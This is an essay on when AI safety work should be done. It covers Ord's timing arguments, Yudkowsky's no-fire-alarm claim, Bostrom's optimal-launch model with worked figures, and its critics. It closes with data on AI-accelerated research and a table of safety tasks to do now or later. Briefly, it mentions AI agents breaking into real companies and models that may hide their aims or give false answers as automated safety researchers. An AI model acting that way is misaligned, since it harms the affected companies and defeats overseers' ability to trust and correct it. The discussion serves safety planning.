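In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks which kinds of work lose value when done early. His main reason for delay is "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant threats less clearly than close ones. Someone who spends a decade on one danger from AI may find that another mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

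He gives four reasons to start early:

- Course setting is finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction. A correction does more good the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement, such as education or a better-run organisation, pays off for longer if it comes first.
- Growth lets early work multiply. Someone who recruits others may gain many hours of later work for each hour spent.
- Serial depth means that some work has to happen in a fixed order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this one, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

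Ord thought it quite plausible that an hour of specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as an hour of research later on, while an hour spent on growth or direction might be worth ten later hours. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility or helps to raise money.

These figures depend on how much time is left. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, and the most prominent researchers said 2050. If a group grows by 20% a year, one member becomes about 95 after 25 years but about two after four. As of 2026, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Google DeepMind says in its safety plan that highly capable AGI by 2030 is plausible. If these dates are right, recruitment has lost much of its advantage over direct research since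 2014, and researchers can see the problem more clearly. But Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will transform the world, and that people should spread their work across the possible dates.

Ord's categories also apply to research on implementation. Estimating the resources a particular safe design would need is specific research, and it may be wasted if developers choose another design. Finding out which kinds of design could be competitive is course setting, because it affects what researchers work on for the next few years.

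### Waiting for a signal

Anyone who plans to start the implementation work later needs a way to tell when to start. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there will be no clear sign that AGI is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction with uranium, and three years later he did it. If the people closest to an invention can't tell that it is near, people further away are unlikely to.

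Yudkowsky also doubted that people would act on the signs they did see. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reacted to the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm is useful partly because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected people to be able to dispute every sign that AGI was near until somebody had built it.

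Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and many inventions that experts called distant were in fact distant. The events of 2026 are better evidence, though they only partly support Yudkowsky. OpenAI paused some of its work when AI agents broke into real companies, so a warning can change what a developer does. But the break-ins did not bring agreement, since Yann LeCun was still unconcerned about human extinction.

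A planner can partly solve the problem by deciding in advance what will count as the signal to start. For example, a laboratory could promise to begin a task when its agents pass a certain test. But the results may be unclear, as when Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. It is safer to set a date as well, and to start at whichever comes first. Yudkowsky's advice to people who wanted to work on alignment later was to spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they could think of, and then publish it.

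### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long the world should wait before launching a superintelligent AI. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but about 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing.

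In the simplest version with a waiting time, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year. After t years it is

p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ

People die at a rate of m₀ a year before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, for an average of 40 more years of life, and m₁ at 1/1,400, because a person who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live about 1,400 years on average. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

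t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where r = −ln(1 − g). If the result is negative, launching at once is best.

Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, from 20% to 18% and then 16.2%. Here r is 0.1054, so

t = (1/0.1054) × ln(0.20 × 0.1304 / 0.0243) ≈ 0.67 years

or about eight months. By then the risk is down to 18.6%. Another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by about 2.3% of its value, while about 2.5% of people would die, so further waiting costs more than it gains. The eight months make very little difference, because an immediate launch gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years and the best wait gives about 1,121. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, and it raises the expectation from 700 years to about 910.

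The eight-month wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's people die each year. The 2.5% figure is an average over people's remaining lives, so it exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. With 0.8% in the formula, the wait becomes nearly eleven years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would be older by then and dying faster. The versions of the model that discount the future and assume a better life after AGI are less sensitive to the death rate.

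Bostrom's more detailed model lets the speed of safety progress change. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study its predecessors and develop theory. Once it exists they can examine the real system and use it to help them, which he calls a "safety windfall". In one of his scenarios AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, before progress slows again. With a starting risk of 20%, these rates give:

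| Plan | Years until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI at once and launch it | 0 | 20% |
| Reach AGI at once, then pause for 1.3 years | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| Take five years to reach AGI and launch it | 5 | 15.5% |
| Take five years, then pause for 9.4 months | 5.8 | 9.4% |

The second plan is best in the model because the extra four and a half years in the last plan reduce the risk by only about one percentage point. Many of Bostrom's other settings give a similar result for the same reason, so he summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

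Bostrom assumed the 70% and 25% rates for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If Byrnes is right that researchers may see a fault without knowing how to fix it, the windfall could be far smaller. If the pause doesn't happen, developers who rushed and then had to launch would face a risk of 20%, compared with 15.5% if they had taken the five years. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came to less than a month in total. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement between rivals or action by governments, and somebody would have to prepare it before AGI arrived.

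Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong too. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to pause again. Research might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose lives the model counts

The case for hurrying rests on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, they gain expected years of life whenever

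(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk of killing everyone. Any risk below about 97% passes this test. If a successful launch would give people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

The best wait is much longer for someone who also cares about future generations, because individual deaths during the wait then matter much less than whether humanity survives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers that humanity faces while it waits. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and the risk from AGI again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 29 years, compared with Bostrom's eight months. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

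Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would not accept anything like a 95% risk of death, or even 1%, for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and complains that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never mentions consent. In the comments on that paper, another critic argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a tiny chance of immortality. A different commenter found the model's ethics unpersuasive because they leave out much of what ordinary people want, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom replied to this commenter that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately.

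### How much help will AI give?

People who want to leave work until later often expect AI to do much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) looks at research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 23% of these tasks without help in March and 46% in October. If a project consists of four such tasks in a row, and success on each is independent of the others, the agents' chance of finishing it unaided rose from about 0.3% to 4.5%.

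The results vary greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may pick those that suit an agent, which would make the 46% too optimistic for research as a whole. Or they may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case progress since March is greater than it looks.

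Even if AI helps a laboratory complete more tasks, the laboratory's overall progress may not speed up by as much. If AI did 46% of a two-year project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would still take 13 months. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the company's position may be changing.

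None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is plausible for running experiments, where a person can check the result, but less clear for deciding whether a model is hiding its aims, because nobody has a reliable test for that. An automated researcher with the same fault as the system it studies may also give a false answer.

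Faster safety research might not be enough either. Suppose AGI needs four more years of work and making it safe needs six. If AI doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives after two years, but the safety work takes three. The safety work has to speed up more than the rest, and that depends on how much computing power developers give it.

A comment on Byrnes's 2023 post used this point to argue for starting the late stage sooner. If only three laboratories had the best models and one of them cared mainly about safety, about a third of the automated research might go to safety. Two years later there might be eight such laboratories, and the share might be only an eighth. The commenter admitted that this assumes the models are useful for safety research and safe enough to use. It also assumes that the careful laboratory stays careful. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the growing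 speed is a reason for caution. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### What to do now and what to leave

A task is worth doing now if it takes years no matter how many people or AIs work on it, if its result could change developers' choice of which kind of AGI to build, or if it will become harder as AGI approaches. It is worth deferring if it depends on details of the finished system and people could do it quickly once they had those details.

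| Task | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look for unfixable flaws in each kind of AGI | Now | Every year spent on the wrong kind puts the safer one further behind |
| Compare roughly how expensive different kinds of safe design would be | Now | The answer affects which research to fund, and a rough one may be enough |
| Work out basic concepts, such as what it means for an AGI's goals to stay stable | Now | The steps may have to follow one another, and AI has not yet proved that it can do them |
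| Build and test monitoring tools | Now | They need years of debugging, and today's agents already provide realistic tests |
| Negotiate how rivals would pause, and who may stop an AGI | Now | A useful pause may be longer than any developer's lead, and agreement will be harder to reach during a sprint |
| Train safety researchers | Now, with less emphasis on slow recruitment if AGI is near | Late-stage projects will need experienced people at once |
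| Check the finished system's code and weights for faults | Later | They don't exist yet |
| Set the exact limits of a monitor or the pass mark of a final test | Later | They depend on how the system behaves |
| Estimate the final cost of one design to within a few per cent | Later | Safeguards can become much cheaper within a year, and developers may choose another design |
| Run large sets of routine experiments | Later, unless a decision needs the results now | Agents may soon do them more cheaply |

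Some of the deferred tasks need preparation now. A laboratory can't write the final test for a system it hasn't built, but it can decide who will write the test, how many weeks they will have and who may stop the launch if the system fails the test. If it leaves those decisions until the system is ready, the people making them will already know what they would lose by delaying the launch.
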